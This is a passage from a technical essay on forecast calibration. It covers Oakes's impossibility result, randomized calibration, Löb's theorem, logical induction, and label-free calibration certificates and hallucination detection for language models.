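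The statistician Joseph Kadane, in a comment printed with Dawid's paper, accepted the theorem but did not think it was cause for alarm. He pointed out that coherence is a very weak requirement. A person who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day is coherent. To write down $\Pi$ in full, a forecaster would have to work out in advance how it would react to every future observation and discovery in meteorology, which no human can do. Kadane also noted that no finite record contradicts a claim about an infinite limit. His reply makes the theorem less paradoxical, but it also makes the forecaster's certainty less useful to anyone relying on its forecasts in the short term.

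The theorem assumes feedback, but a deployed language model usually never learns whether its answers were right. Without feedback, a coherent system can doubt its own calibration. Suppose a system thinks there is a 50% chance that it is right on 90% of questions of some kind, and a 50% chance that it is right on only half of them. Its confidence in each answer should be 0.7. If it never sees an outcome, it will keep stating 0.7, even though it is certain that the long-run frequency of correct answers will be either 0.9 or 0.5, not 0.7. If it did see the outcomes, its confidence would move towards the correct figure.

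### Outcomes that depend on the forecast

Dawid asked whether a coherent forecaster could be calibrated on every possible sequence of outcomes, in which case its certainty would be justified. He thought this doubtful but not impossible. Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, proved that it is impossible. In his construction, the chance of rain depends on the forecast $x$ through a function $f$ with $f(x)\neq x$ for every $x$, such as $f(x)=x+\frac12$ for $x$ up to $\frac12$ and $f(x)=1-x$ above that. With this function, it rains on 80% of days when the forecast is 30%, and on 10% of days when the forecast is 90%. The function has to jump somewhere, as the chance of success did at the company's 80% threshold for human review.

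Later papers, such as V'yugin (2008), *A game-theoretic version of Oakes' example for randomized forecasting*, use a version without chance, in which it rains if the forecast is below 0.5 and stays dry otherwise. If a forecaster computes its forecasts by a fixed rule, its ECE, with a separate bin for each number, is never below 0.5. Whenever it states a number below 0.5, it rains, so the frequency of rain at that number is 1 and the gap is more than 0.5. Whenever it states 0.5 or more, it stays dry, so the frequency is 0 and the gap is at least 0.5.

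Laplace's rule produces the following sequence:

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast of rain | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/5 | 1/2 | 3/7 |
| Weather | dry | rain | dry | rain | dry | rain |

The pattern continues indefinitely, with a dry day whenever the forecast is exactly 1/2 and a wet day whenever it is slightly less. Over 1,000 days, the gaps add up to about 501. Yet a forecaster that forecast 1/2 every day would have been perfectly calibrated on this sequence, and the forecasts from Laplace's rule differ from 1/2 by a total of only about 1.5. Laplace's rule therefore fails severely on this sequence under ECE, but hardly at all under a measure that treats 0.499 and 0.5 as nearly the same forecast.

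### How common the bad sequences are

Oakes's construction produces one bad sequence for each forecaster. The next dispute was over how much one sequence matters, and *Failure of Calibration Is Typical* (Belot, 2013) recounts it. Mark Schervish proved in 1985 that every forecaster fails on uncountably many sequences, and that there are uncountably many sequences on which every computable forecaster fails. He concluded that "noncalibrability is as much the normal state as calibrability." Dawid replied that these sequences must still be sparse in some sense, because any computable Bayesian forecaster assigns probability zero to the whole set of them.

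Dawid's reply uses the forecasters' own probabilities to measure the bad sequences, but those probabilities are what is in question. Belot uses a standard from topology instead. A set of infinite sequences is nowhere dense if every finite opening can be extended to one that no sequence in the set begins with. A meagre set is a union of countably many nowhere dense sets. Belot calls a property typical if the sequences without it form a meagre set. He proves that a typical sequence, in this sense, defeats any given forecaster, and even defeats all computable forecasters at once.

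The proof uses a game in which two players take turns extending a sequence by as many days as they like. The set of sequences on which a forecaster is calibrated is meagre if the second player can always keep the finished sequence out of it. She does this by applying the rule from Oakes's example on her turns. After $n$ days, applying the rule for $6n$ more days produces an average gap of at least 0.25 on either the low-forecast or the high-forecast days. She can repeat this on every turn, whatever the first player does, so the average gap never settles at zero.

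A typical sequence in Belot's sense can be an unlikely one. The sequences in which the proportion of wet days settles at some value also form a meagre set. With probability one, the proportion of heads from a fair coin settles at one half, so the coin produces an atypical sequence. Belot's theorem gives no reason to expect that a weather service or a language model will be miscalibrated, and he grants that it poses no special problem for a practical statistician. He objects to the philosophical claim that rationality requires certainty of success at a task in which success is rare by a reasonable standard.

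### Random forecasts

In 1998 Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra got around Oakes's result by letting the forecaster choose its number at random. The adversary may know the forecaster's method and the whole history, but it must fix the outcome before seeing the number. If the forecaster is equally likely to say 0.49 or 0.51, the adversary cannot tell whether the forecast will be above or below one half.

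A later version by Foster shows how the method works. The forecaster uses a grid of $m+1$ numbers from 0 to 1, and for each of them it keeps a running bias $\alpha$, which is the sum of forecast minus outcome over the days on which it stated that number. The bias at 0 is never positive and the bias at 1 is never negative. Some neighbouring pair therefore has $\alpha_i\le 0$ and $\alpha_{i+1}\ge 0$. The forecaster states the lower number with probability $q$ and the higher one with probability $1-q$, where

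$$q\,\alpha_i+(1-q)\,\alpha_{i+1}=0.$$

With these odds, the expected change in the sum of the squared biases is nearly the same whether it rains or not, so the adversary can do almost nothing to increase the biases. Over $T$ days, chance fluctuations add an error of order $\sqrt{mT}$ and the spacing of the grid adds one of order $T/m$. The two balance when $m$ is about $T^{1/3}$, which gives a total error of order $T^{2/3}$, so the average error per forecast shrinks like $T^{-1/3}$.

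Nobody improved on the exponent 2/3 for more than two decades. Dagan, Golowich and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking the $T^{2/3}$ Barrier for Sequential Calibration*, proved that a slightly smaller exponent is possible, without specifying it. They also constructed an adversary that forces every forecaster's error to be of order at least $T^{0.54389}$. Dai and Fishelson (2026), in *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond $T^{2/3}$*, gave the first explicit exponent below 2/3, 0.662942288. They proved that a forecaster achieving it exists but did not give an efficient one. *Efficient Sequential Calibration with $O(T^{2/3-\epsilon})$ Error Bound* (2026) gives a forecaster that runs in reasonable time and also beats 2/3, again by an unspecified amount.

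For a million forecasts, ignoring constant factors, these exponents give an average error of about 0.0095 for the best known forecaster and a minimum of about 0.0018 that an adversary can force. The old exponent gives 0.0100, so two years of work have made no practical difference so far. The true rate is still unknown, but it lies between the two current exponents.

The rate is known for measures that treat nearby forecasts as similar. One is the distance to calibration, the smallest total change to the forecasts that would make them perfectly calibrated. Another is smooth calibration error, which measures the worst bias over ranges of similar forecasts rather than at each exact forecast value.

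| Measure, summed over $T$ forecasts | Error that some forecaster can guarantee | Error that some adversary can force |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | order $T^{0.662942288}$, with random forecasts | order $T^{0.54389}$ |
| Smooth calibration error | order $\sqrt T$ | order $\sqrt T$ |
| Distance to calibration | $2\sqrt T+1$, without randomness | order $\sqrt T$ |

The forecaster in the last row comes from *An Elementary Predictor Obtaining $2\sqrt{T}+1$ Distance to Calibration* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024). The forecaster finds the same kind of neighbouring pair on a grid and states either number. After the outcome, it records the day under whichever of the two was closer. These records describe an imaginary forecaster that knows each outcome in advance, and the bias at each grid number never exceeds 1 in size. The real forecasts differ from the imaginary ones by at most one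 grid step a day. With $\sqrt T$ steps in the grid, the biases add up to at most about $\sqrt T$, and so do the daily differences. This works on every sequence, including those built by Oakes's rule, so the impossibility for deterministic forecasters depends on a measure that can jump when a forecast barely changes.

Ji and Gu (2026), in *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration*, proved that $\sqrt T$ is the best possible rate for both measures, improving on the previous lower bound of $T^{1/3}$. Fair coin flips are not enough to force $\sqrt T$, because a forecaster can gradually cancel an accumulated error by biasing its later forecasts slightly. Ji and Gu's adversary makes this correction harder by shifting the chance of rain in the same direction as the accumulated error. They credit GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, with developing part of the proof under their guidance.

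V'yugin shows that randomness has a limit too. If the forecaster's possible numbers always lie at least $\Delta$ apart, an adversary can repeatedly push the average error back up to $0.25\Delta$, either on forecasts above one half or on the rest. For forecasts in whole percentages, that is a quarter of a percentage point, which hardly matters in practice.

### Passing the test without knowing anything

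The Foster–Vohra forecaster uses only its past forecasts and their outcomes, not clouds or air pressure, yet it passes the calibration test no matter what the weather does. Passing the test therefore doesn't prove that a forecaster has any knowledge of its subject.

Stricter tests of the same kind do not fix this. The economist Ehud Lehrer showed in 2001 that an ignorant forecaster can also be calibrated on subsets of days picked out by inspection rules, and in 2003 Alvaro Sandroni extended the conclusion to a much wider class of tests. Suppose that a test runs for a fixed number of days and gives anyone who states the true probabilities at least a 95% chance of passing, whatever those probabilities are. The test can be treated as a game against an adversary who chooses the weather. A forecaster who knew the adversary's random strategy could state the true probabilities and pass. By von Neumann's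 minimax theorem, the order of play does not matter in such a game, so some random forecasting strategy passes about 95% of the time without knowledge of the adversary's strategy.

The argument covers tests that examine one forecaster alone. A tester can learn more by comparing two. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2023) considers two models that disagree substantially on many cases. The tester uses the disagreement to find a large group of cases on which the models' average predictions differ. The actual average in that group cannot match both, so the data show that at least one model is wrong, and the tester can correct it. The process ends when the models nearly agree, which may happen before either gives the true probabilities.

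A language model that answers a fixed set of test questions cannot carry out the Foster–Vohra strategy, because it gets no feedback between answers. A developer who adjusts a model's confidence figures as outcomes arrive could carry it out, even if the underlying model guessed at random. The resulting calibration would be real, and users could rely on it on average, but it would come from the adjustment procedure, and a measure of discrimination would show that the model was guessing.

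### Löb's theorem

A reasoner that deals in proofs instead of probabilities faces a limit of its own. Let $F$ be a consistent formal system with computably listable axioms that include basic arithmetic, and write $\Box P$ for the arithmetical statement that $F$ proves $P$. It would be natural for a reasoner that uses $F$ to accept $\Box P\to P$ for every $P$, which means that whatever it proves is true. Martin Löb showed in 1955 that $F$ can prove an instance of this principle only where it can already prove $P$ itself:

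$$\text{if } F\vdash \Box P\to P,\ \text{ then } F\vdash P.$$

The proof uses a sentence $L$ that refers to its own provability. By the same kind of self-reference that the recursion theorem gives to programs, $F$ proves that $L$ is equivalent to $\Box L\to P$. The argument then goes as follows:

1. If $F$ proves $L$, it also proves $\Box L\to P$, because the two are equivalent. It also proves $\Box L$, because $F$ can verify its own proofs. From these it proves $P$. $F$ can carry out this reasoning itself, so $F\vdash\Box L\to\Box P$.
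2. Assume that $F\vdash\Box P\to P$. Together with step 1, this gives $F\vdash\Box L\to P$.
3. But $\Box L\to P$ is equivalent to $L$, so $F\vdash L$, and therefore $F\vdash\Box L$.
4. Steps 2 and 3 together give $F\vdash P$.

If $F$ proved $\Box P\to P$ for every $P$, it would prove every $P$, including $0=1$, and would be inconsistent. A consistent reasoner therefore cannot prove that everything it proves is true. Taking $0=1$ for $P$ gives Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, since $\Box(0=1)\to 0=1$ amounts to the claim that $F$ is consistent.

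A stronger system can prove the principle for $F$ but not for itself. The theorem limits only what $F$ can prove, so it does not stop a reasoner from being 99.9% confident that its proofs are sound, which would be enough for most purposes.

### Logical induction

*Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and four co-authors associated with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, studies a reasoner that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before it has had time to prove or refute them. A coherent Bayesian in Dawid's sense cannot do this, because the laws of probability require it to give every provable statement probability one from the start.

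Garrabrant and colleagues treat a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market, where a share in a statement pays 1 if the statement is true. A separate process steadily publishes new theorems. Traders are efficient programs that buy and sell according to the prices. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. The paper gives an algorithm that satisfies this condition and derives the reasoner's other properties from the condition.

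Calibration is one of them. Suppose the theorem process eventually proves or disproves every statement in an efficiently generated sequence, and the reasoner gives some of them a probability between 0.6 and 0.7. If the proportion of true statements among these converges, its limit is between 0.6 and 0.7, because otherwise a trader could profit from the bias forever. If the proportion doesn't converge, it still comes arbitrarily close to that range infinitely often. Calibration here is a guarantee in Kim's sense as well as a belief, because the theorem process supplies the true answers.

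A logical inductor can also handle a version of Oakes's trap. For each day, a statement asserts that its own price on that day is below one half. These statements' prices converge to one half. A trader who knew which side of one half each price fell on could profit, but traders' orders must vary continuously with the price, so no trader can exploit a difference that shrinks to zero. The continuity requirement serves the same purpose here as the random draw in Foster and Vohra's method.

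The reasoner also comes to trust its later beliefs. If it supposes that it will later give a statement a probability above $p$, its present probability for the statement given that supposition is roughly at least $p$, with an error that shrinks toward zero over time. It becomes nearly certain that no proof up to a given length derives a contradiction from its axioms, where the length can grow as fast as any computable function of time. But if the axioms are consistent, its probability that no proof of any length derives a contradiction stays below one, in keeping with Gödel's theorem.

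These results all hold in the limit, and the theorems give no bound on how long the reasoner takes to become calibrated to within, say, five percentage points. The algorithm is also far too slow to run on any problem of interest. Logical induction shows that calibration and self-trust are possible for a reasoner that cannot prove its own soundness, but it does not provide a method for building them into a language model.

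### Believing oneself to be reliably wrong

In *I Can't Believe I'm Stupid* (2005), the philosophers Andy Egan and Adam Elga argue that a rational agent can never believe that it is an anti-expert, someone whose confident beliefs on a subject are reliably false. It can believe this about other people and its past self.

Let $x$ be a coherent agent's confidence in a single statement, and suppose the agent knows $x$. Call the agent badly wrong if $x$ is at least 0.9 and the statement is false, or if $x$ is at most 0.1 and the statement is true. If $x$ is at least 0.9, the probability the agent assigns to being badly wrong is $1-x$, which is at most 0.1. If $x$ is at most 0.1, that probability is $x$, which is also at most 0.1. If $x$ is between 0.1 and 0.9, the agent knows it is not badly wrong. A coherent agent that knows its own confidence in a statement can therefore never think it more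 than 10% likely that it is badly wrong about that statement.

Egan and Elga conclude that an agent with strong evidence that it is an anti-expert on a subject should change its beliefs about that subject until it no longer counts as one. For example, a driver who learns that her first impression of which way to turn is usually wrong can form a more reliable belief by reversing it, concluding that she should turn right when her impression is that she should turn left.

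One objection is that agents do not always know their own beliefs. People often learn what they think from their own behaviour, and the calculation fails if the agent is unsure what $x$ is. Nicholas Bommarito argued in 2010 that real people, as opposed to ideal reasoners, can become more rational by believing they are anti-experts.

In a harder case, the agent cannot escape by changing its mind. Suppose a machine scans the agent's brain and turns on a light if and only if the agent's confidence that the light will come on is below one half. The agent has watched the machine work a thousand times. If the agent knows its confidence is below one half, it should be sure the light will come on, which would put its confidence above one half. If it knows its confidence is one half or more, it should be sure the light will stay off. This is Oakes's rule from the agent's point of view, and no coherent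 set of beliefs fits both what the agent knows about itself and its evidence about the machine. Egan and Elga would have the agent reject the claim about the machine. David Christensen, who wrote about self-doubt in 2007, holds that ideals of rationality can conflict for an agent with evidence of its own unreliability, so coherence may not always take priority.

The argument allows modest self-reports. On questions with four options, a system can coherently believe that it is right only 30% of the time if it gives each answer it chooses a confidence of 30%. On a yes-or-no question, it cannot coherently answer "yes" with 20% confidence, because it would then be 80% confident in "no". A language model can still do this if it generates the answer and the confidence through separate computations. If the 20% is well calibrated, a user can take the opposite answer and be right 80% of the time.

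## What can be learned about calibration without true outcomes

A deployed system often gets no feedback, because outcomes arrive weeks late or never and checking answers by hand is expensive. The developer still has the questions, the system's answers, its confidence figures and the model itself. No estimate of calibration error based on these alone is accurate for every possible set of true outcomes, but some checks that don't use true outcomes can prove that a system is miscalibrated.

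### Two worlds with the same data

Suppose a system names the mayor of any town and gives every answer a confidence of 0.9. On the day before nationwide local elections, 90% of its answers are correct. Every sitting mayor then loses, and none of its answers is correct. The system gives the same answers with the same confidence before and after the elections, but its calibration error rises from 0 to 0.9.

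A label-free estimate $V$ uses only data that are identical on the two days, so it has the same value on both. Whatever that value is,

$$|V-0|+|V-0.9|\ge 0.9,$$

and the estimate is therefore off by at least 0.45 on one of the days. Asking about more towns does not help, because the extra answers are also the same on both days. If the estimate involves random choices, the inequality holds for its average error.

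This is the argument behind Theorem 7 of *The Verification Tax*, an April 2026 preprint by Jason Wang, an independent researcher. The theorem gives a worst-case error of 0.5, but it uses a world in which accuracy exceeds confidence by 1, which is possible only at a confidence of 0. At a confidence of 0.9, accuracy would have to be 190%. For a system that always states $c$, the true calibration error can be anything from 0 to the larger of $c$ and $1-c$, so the worst-case error of any estimate is at least half of that larger value. This lower bound is 0.45 at $c=0.9$ and never less than 0.25. An auditor who always reports the midpoint of the range achieves this minimum, so no label-free method can have a smaller worst-case error.

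Suppose the earlier system, which states a confidence of 0.9 on half its answers and 0.6 on the rest, had no labels. By the same reasoning, its calibration error, which was 0.05 when computed with labels, could then be anywhere between 0 and 0.75.

The theorem covers every signal that an auditor can compute from the model, such as whether it gives the same answer when asked repeatedly. Wang also applies it to a second model that acts as a judge and sees only the questions and answers. A system cannot make up for the missing labels by marking its answers against themselves, either. Every answer would then count as correct, and at a confidence of 0.9 the measured error would be 0.1 whatever the truth. (The paper's appendix says it would be zero, which contradicts the paper's own definition.)

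Theorem 11 deals with an auditor who has some labels and can also inspect the model's parameters, architecture and training data. The auditor's worst-case error still has a lower bound that shrinks only as the number of labels grows. This access to the model and its training data reduces the number of labels needed only if it narrows down how accuracy can depend on confidence. For example, an auditor who knew that accuracy was always a fixed multiple of confidence would need only a modest number of labels to estimate that multiple.

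The proof of one of the paper's corollaries shows that, for every calibration error $\delta$, a given label-free estimate is off by at least $\delta/2$ either in some world with exactly that error or in a calibrated one. The corollary itself omits the second possibility. This makes it too strong, because an estimate that always equals $\delta$ is exactly right in every world with that error.

### Does self-evaluation carry "zero information"?

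Theorem 7 of *The Verification Tax* shows that no estimate of calibration made without labels is accurate in every world. *The Verification Tax* sums this up by saying that self-evaluation without labels provides "exactly zero information about calibration", which the theorem does not show. How much an auditor can learn from unlabelled data depends on which worlds are plausible. Suppose labelled tests of twenty similar systems all found accuracy between 0 and 10 percentage points below confidence. An auditor who expects the same of the next system can estimate its calibration error as 0.05 and expect to be off by at most 0.05. This estimate relies on the assumption that the new system resembles the old ones, and the theorem shows that some such assumption is unavoidable.

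The theorem also keeps the model fixed while the facts vary. Real models are trained on text, and the text depends on the facts. If the capital of France were Lyon, the training text would say so and the model would probably answer "Lyon". In the theorem's bad world, the text is the same but the facts are different. This can easily happen with facts that have changed since training, mistakes that many writers repeat, and questions about the future, but it is far-fetched for the capital of France. The same objection applies to the result about judges, because a judge that can answer many of the questions correctly in effect has labels, though of unknown quality.

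Wang's experiments don't support the phrase either. He grouped each model's answers to multiple-choice questions by confidence, then tested whether confidence correlated with the size of the gap between confidence and accuracy. According to the abstract, the correlation was not significant in 80% of cases. The main text reports 89% of 14 cases, which is impossible, since 12 out of 14 is 86% and 13 out of 14 is 93%. The 80% may come from an appendix that lists ten correlations, eight of them not significant.

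On MMLU, a benchmark of 14,042 exam-style questions, the paper reports correlations of 0.39 to 0.53 and describes them as near zero. These are moderate correlations, and a likely reason most were not significant is that there were so few groups to compare. The three models' confidence was above 0.99 on 77% to 92% of the questions, which left few answers at other levels. Three of the ten correlations in the appendix are −0.50 with a p-value of 0.67, which is the p-value the standard formula gives for that correlation with just three groups, where only a perfect ordering could have counted as significant.

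The theorem depends on its short proof, so better data would not have tested it. The empirical claims come from a single-author preprint with inconsistent figures and deserve little weight.

### Answers that contradict each other

If a system answers a single yes-or-no question about many inputs, and either answer is possible for each input, nobody can show without labels that it is miscalibrated. Whatever probabilities it states, "yes" could be correct exactly that often.

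A system's answers to logically related questions can show that it is miscalibrated, even when the true outcomes are unknown. Suppose that over many customer messages, a system gives an average probability of 0.8 to "this message asks for a refund" and also 0.8 to "this message does not ask for a refund". The true frequencies add up to 1, but the averages add up to 1.6. The calibration errors on the two questions must therefore total at least 0.6, an average of at least 0.3 per question.

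Takahiro Kato turns this observation into a general method in *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (October 2026). He calls a lower bound of this kind a certificate. One system he considers is Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe AI that returns probabilities instead of text so that other software can act on them, for example by sending a message to the billing department. Jev answers each question separately, so its probabilities need not be coherent.

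Kato reports audits in which other researchers found that a system's probabilities are often inconsistent with one another. The sum of Jev's probabilities for a label and its negation differed from 1 by 0.064 on average, about five times the variation between repeated calls. Its probabilities for three mutually exclusive labels added up to 1.14 on average. When the auditors split a decision into broad categories and then into finer ones, the two sets of probabilities differed by an average of 0.219 to 0.349 across three data sets, on a scale where 1 is complete disagreement.

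The figure of 1.14 is evidence of miscalibration because the true frequencies of three mutually exclusive labels add up to at most 1. If that average holds for the whole population, the three calibration errors average at least 0.047. The figure of 0.064 is not enough on its own to show miscalibration, because it may combine sums above 1 with sums below 1. Suppose an event $A$ occurs for half of all inputs. A system gives $A$ a probability of 1 when it occurs and 0 when it doesn't, and always gives "not $A$" a probability of 0.5. Its two probabilities never add up to 1, but each is perfectly calibrated. TypeSafe's documentation therefore did not contradict itself when it described Jev as calibrated and advised users not to expect arithmetic identities to hold between separate questions.

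What an auditor can prove therefore depends on the kind of calibration in question. Kato illustrates this with four equally common types of input:

| Type of input | Probability stated for $A$ | Probability stated for "not $A$" | Sum | Frequency of $A$ in the most favourable world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 3/2 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1/4 | 5/4 | 1 |

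Each question has an average stated probability of 1/2, so a check of the averages finds nothing wrong.

Joint calibration compares the stated probabilities with the frequencies among inputs that received the same pair of answers. Here, each such group is a single type. For each type, the errors on the two questions add up to at least the distance between 1 and the sum of the two stated probabilities. These distances are 1/2, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, which average 3/8, so the average error per question is at least 3/16.

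Marginal calibration, the usual kind, is checked separately for each question, over all inputs that received the same answer to it. Types 1 and 2 can now be error-free, as in the previous example. On type 3, the system gives $A$ a probability of 0 and "not $A$" a probability of 3/4. These sum to 3/4 instead of 1, so the two errors add up to at least 1/4. Type 1 inputs also receive 0 for $A$, but they cannot offset any of this error, because the frequency of $A$ cannot be below 0. Type 4 is the mirror image. Types 3 and 4 make up half of all inputs, so the total error is at least 1/8, or 1/16 per question. The world in the last column has exactly this error, so no larger bound can be proved. An auditor who reported a marginal error of 3/16 would be claiming three times the error that can be proved from the answers.

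Kato proves that for any system with finitely many possible answers, the largest provable bound equals the profit that a bettor can guarantee. The bettor treats each stated probability as the price of a ticket that pays 1 if the event occurs. On type 3, buying both the "$A$" and "not $A$" tickets costs 3/4, and one of them must pay 1. On type 4, selling both brings in 5/4, and the bettor must pay out only 1. To profit on types 1 and 2, the bettor must buy "not $A$" tickets on type 1 and sell them on type 2, but their price is 1/2 on both. A bettor who decides on each ticket from its own price therefore cannot tell these two types apart and can guarantee 1/16 per question. Seeing both prices before deciding raises the guarantee to 3/16.

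The exact marginal bound can jump when answers barely change. In the earlier example of two calibrated questions, suppose the system states 0.499 for "not $A$" when it states 0 for $A$, and 0.501 when it states 1. The bettor can now tell from the price of the "not $A$" ticket whether the system stated 0 or 1 for $A$, and the bound jumps from 0 to about 0.25. Rounding the answers to two decimals returns the bound to 0. Kato solves this by limiting how quickly the bettor's stake can change with the price. The resulting bound may be smaller, but it changes gradually and is positive whenever the exact bound is.

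### Certificates for real systems

Kato tested four systems on two public data sets and registered his analysis plan before collecting the main data. In AG News, each item is a news article on one of four topics. Each system chose among the four topics and also gave separate probabilities that each topic did and did not apply, making 12 probabilities per article. DBpedia-14 has 14 categories, and each system gave 47 probabilities per item.

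| System | Certificate on AG News | Certificate on DBpedia-14 |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.029 | None |
| Eikos-4B | 0.095 | 0.054 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.185 | 0.194 |
| DeBERTa classifier | 0.070 | 0.032 |

All seven certificates are positive, and their bounds first became positive after 170 to 1,580 items. If the items are independent draws from one population, there is at most a 5% chance that any of the seven overstates the true error. Jev has no certificate on DBpedia-14 because it did not meet the registered criterion in a pilot, where its bound was 0.

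When Kato used the labels to estimate the actual errors, the certificates were between about half and nine tenths of those estimates. A simpler method that checks only whether the average probabilities are coherent gave results within 0.009 of the full method in every case, so a developer could get most of the same information from that check alone.

A certificate covers a whole set of questions and does not identify which answer is wrong. If a system gives a probability of 0.8 to both $A$ and "not $A$", either probability could be correct. The certificate also depends on the auditor having the logic right. If the auditor treats a list of topics as complete when it isn't, even a calibrated system can receive a positive certificate.

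A certificate of zero means "not refuted". The coherent forecaster in the desert would receive a certificate of zero, although its 90% forecast is off by 87 percentage points. No certificate would have changed when the mayors lost their elections, because the system's answers stayed the same.

A developer can also reduce a certificate to zero by making the answers coherent. Changing 0.8 and 0.8 to 0.5 and 0.5 reduces the sum of the two squared errors from 0.68 to 0.50, whether or not $A$ occurs. This improvement requires no labels, and Kato explains that moving incoherent answers to the nearest coherent ones never makes the Brier score worse. But the same adjustment can increase the marginal calibration error, and the certificates can no longer detect that error afterwards.

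### Two models that cannot both be calibrated

Contradictions between two models can serve the same purpose. Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration without Ground Truth*, call two models mutually calibrated if there is some possible world in which both are calibrated. In one of their examples, a model gives an investment a 10% chance of doubling in half of all cases and a 70% chance in the other half, for an average of 40%. A second model always says 50%. They cannot both be calibrated, because the investment would have to double in 40% and in 50% of cases. (Kato shows that his betting argument covers this situation too.)

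The contradiction alone does not show which model is wrong. If the second model is known to be calibrated, however, the first model's average is 10 points too low. The smallest correction is to change its figures to 20% and 80%. If the true rates in the two halves are $a$ and $b$, with $a+b=1$, the Brier score improves by

$$\tfrac12\bigl[(0.1-a)^2-(0.2-a)^2+(0.7-b)^2-(0.8-b)^2\bigr]=0.01.$$

The improvement is the same for every such $a$ and $b$, so nobody needs to know them. Kong and colleagues prove that when one of the two models is calibrated, there is a way to correct the other without labels that is guaranteed never to hurt it, and sometimes to help it, if and only if the two are not mutually calibrated.

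They tested the method on three families of language models with about 8 billion parameters. In each family, the base model has learned only to predict text, and the instruct model has had further training to follow instructions. Instruct models are usually more accurate but less well calibrated, so the base model served as the reference. These are the calibration errors on MMLU-Redux, a revised version of MMLU:

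| Model family | Base | Instruct | Instruct after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.031 | 0.127 | 0.035 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.021 | 0.253 | 0.134 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 0.053 | 0.166 | 0.022 |

The correction used no labels, but researchers know from labelled tests that base models tend to be better calibrated. The assumption that the base model is well calibrated can also fail. On CommonsenseQA, another benchmark, the Ministral base model had a calibration error of 0.135, so the guarantee for a perfectly calibrated reference did not apply, although the correction still reduced the instruct model's error from 0.169 to 0.057. For imperfect references, Kong and colleagues prove a guarantee that gets weaker as the reference's error grows.

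Agreement between models proves nothing by itself. Two models that always say 50% are mutually calibrated even if the event never happens.

### Detecting hallucinations from true statements alone

An auditor may have many true statements, for example from textbooks, but no list of false ones. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) examines whether true statements alone are enough to determine if a model ever says anything false.

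The framework starts with a list of possible worlds, each with its own set of true statements. An adversary secretly chooses one as the real world and reveals its true statements one by one. The adversary can use any order and repeat statements, but every true statement must eventually appear. The detector can check whether any statement is true in any world on the list, and whether the model would produce it. After each new statement, the detector guesses whether the model hallucinates, meaning that at least one of its possible outputs is false in the real world. The detector succeeds if its guesses are all correct from some point on, however late.

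An example based on E. Mark Gold's 1967 work shows how hallucination detection can fail. Number the statements 1, 2, 3 and so on. In world $n$, only the first $n$ statements are true, and in one further world all of them are. The model produces every statement, so it hallucinates in every world except the last. The adversary repeats statement 1 until the detector outputs "hallucinates". This must happen eventually, or the detector would fail in world 1. The adversary then adds statement 2 and repeats the first two until the detector outputs "hallucinates" again, and so on. Over the whole infinite sequence, the adversary reveals every statement as true, so the model never hallucinates, but the detector wrongly outputs "hallucinates" infinitely many times. At each stage, the statements revealed so far don't determine whether a missing statement is false or just hasn't appeared yet.

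Karbasi and colleagues prove that detection is possible exactly when a learner could eventually identify the real world from statements that are true in it, a problem known as language identification in the limit. One direction of the proof is simple, since a detector that has identified the world can check each of the model's outputs against it.

For the other direction, suppose a detector exists. The learner treats each candidate world as a model that produces all of that world's true statements, and runs the detector on it. If a candidate lacks a statement that is true in the real world, that statement eventually appears and rules the candidate out. If a candidate contains every true statement plus some false ones, the detector eventually flags the candidate as hallucinating. The learner picks the first candidate on its list that passes both tests, and from some point on this is always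 the real world.

Dana Angluin showed in 1980 which lists of worlds allow identification, and Karbasi and colleagues conclude that detection is impossible for most lists. However, their own example does allow detection, although they say that it doesn't. In it, the true statements of world $i$ are the multiples of $i$. The smallest number revealed so far is eventually $i$ itself, so a learner can identify the world by always guessing that number, and by their theorem a detector exists too.

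If the adversary must instead reveal every statement, true or false, with a correct label, detection is always possible. The detector outputs "does not hallucinate" until it receives a false statement that the model would produce, and "hallucinates" from then on. If the model can produce a false statement, that statement eventually appears. Karbasi and colleagues take this as theoretical support for training with human feedback, but requiring every false statement to appear eventually with the right label is a very strong assumption. They leave open how many labelled errors a detector needs in practice and whether it could still work if some labels were incorrect.

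They also leave open whether a detector could at least determine whether the share of false outputs exceeds some threshold. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) relaxes the framework in a similar way for systems that produce statements, by allowing them to keep making errors at a limited rate.

Even with labelled errors, only the guess "hallucinates" is ever final, since the next labelled statement could always be one of the model's errors.

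## How many labelled checks a reliability claim needs

A finite run of correct answers cannot prove that a system never errs, but it does limit how high the system's error rate is likely to be. Suppose an auditor picks $n$ questions at random from those that people put to the system, and all $n$ answers turn out to be correct. If the system's error rate were $p$, the chance of such a clean record would be $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on the error rate is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

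$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac3n.$$

After 300 correct answers in a row, the error rate could still be 1%. A system that errs once in 100 answers gets through 300 checks without an error about one time in 20. Supporting a claim of at most one error in 10,000 answers, at the same 95% confidence, takes about 30,000 checks without an error. In general, $n$ checks without an error give an upper bound of about $3/n$ on the error rate, and if one error turns up, the bound rises to about $4.7/n$.

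The $3/n$ rule works for any system, however it produces its answers. It needs only randomly chosen questions and correct labels, though neither is easy to get.

### Why calibration takes more labels than accuracy

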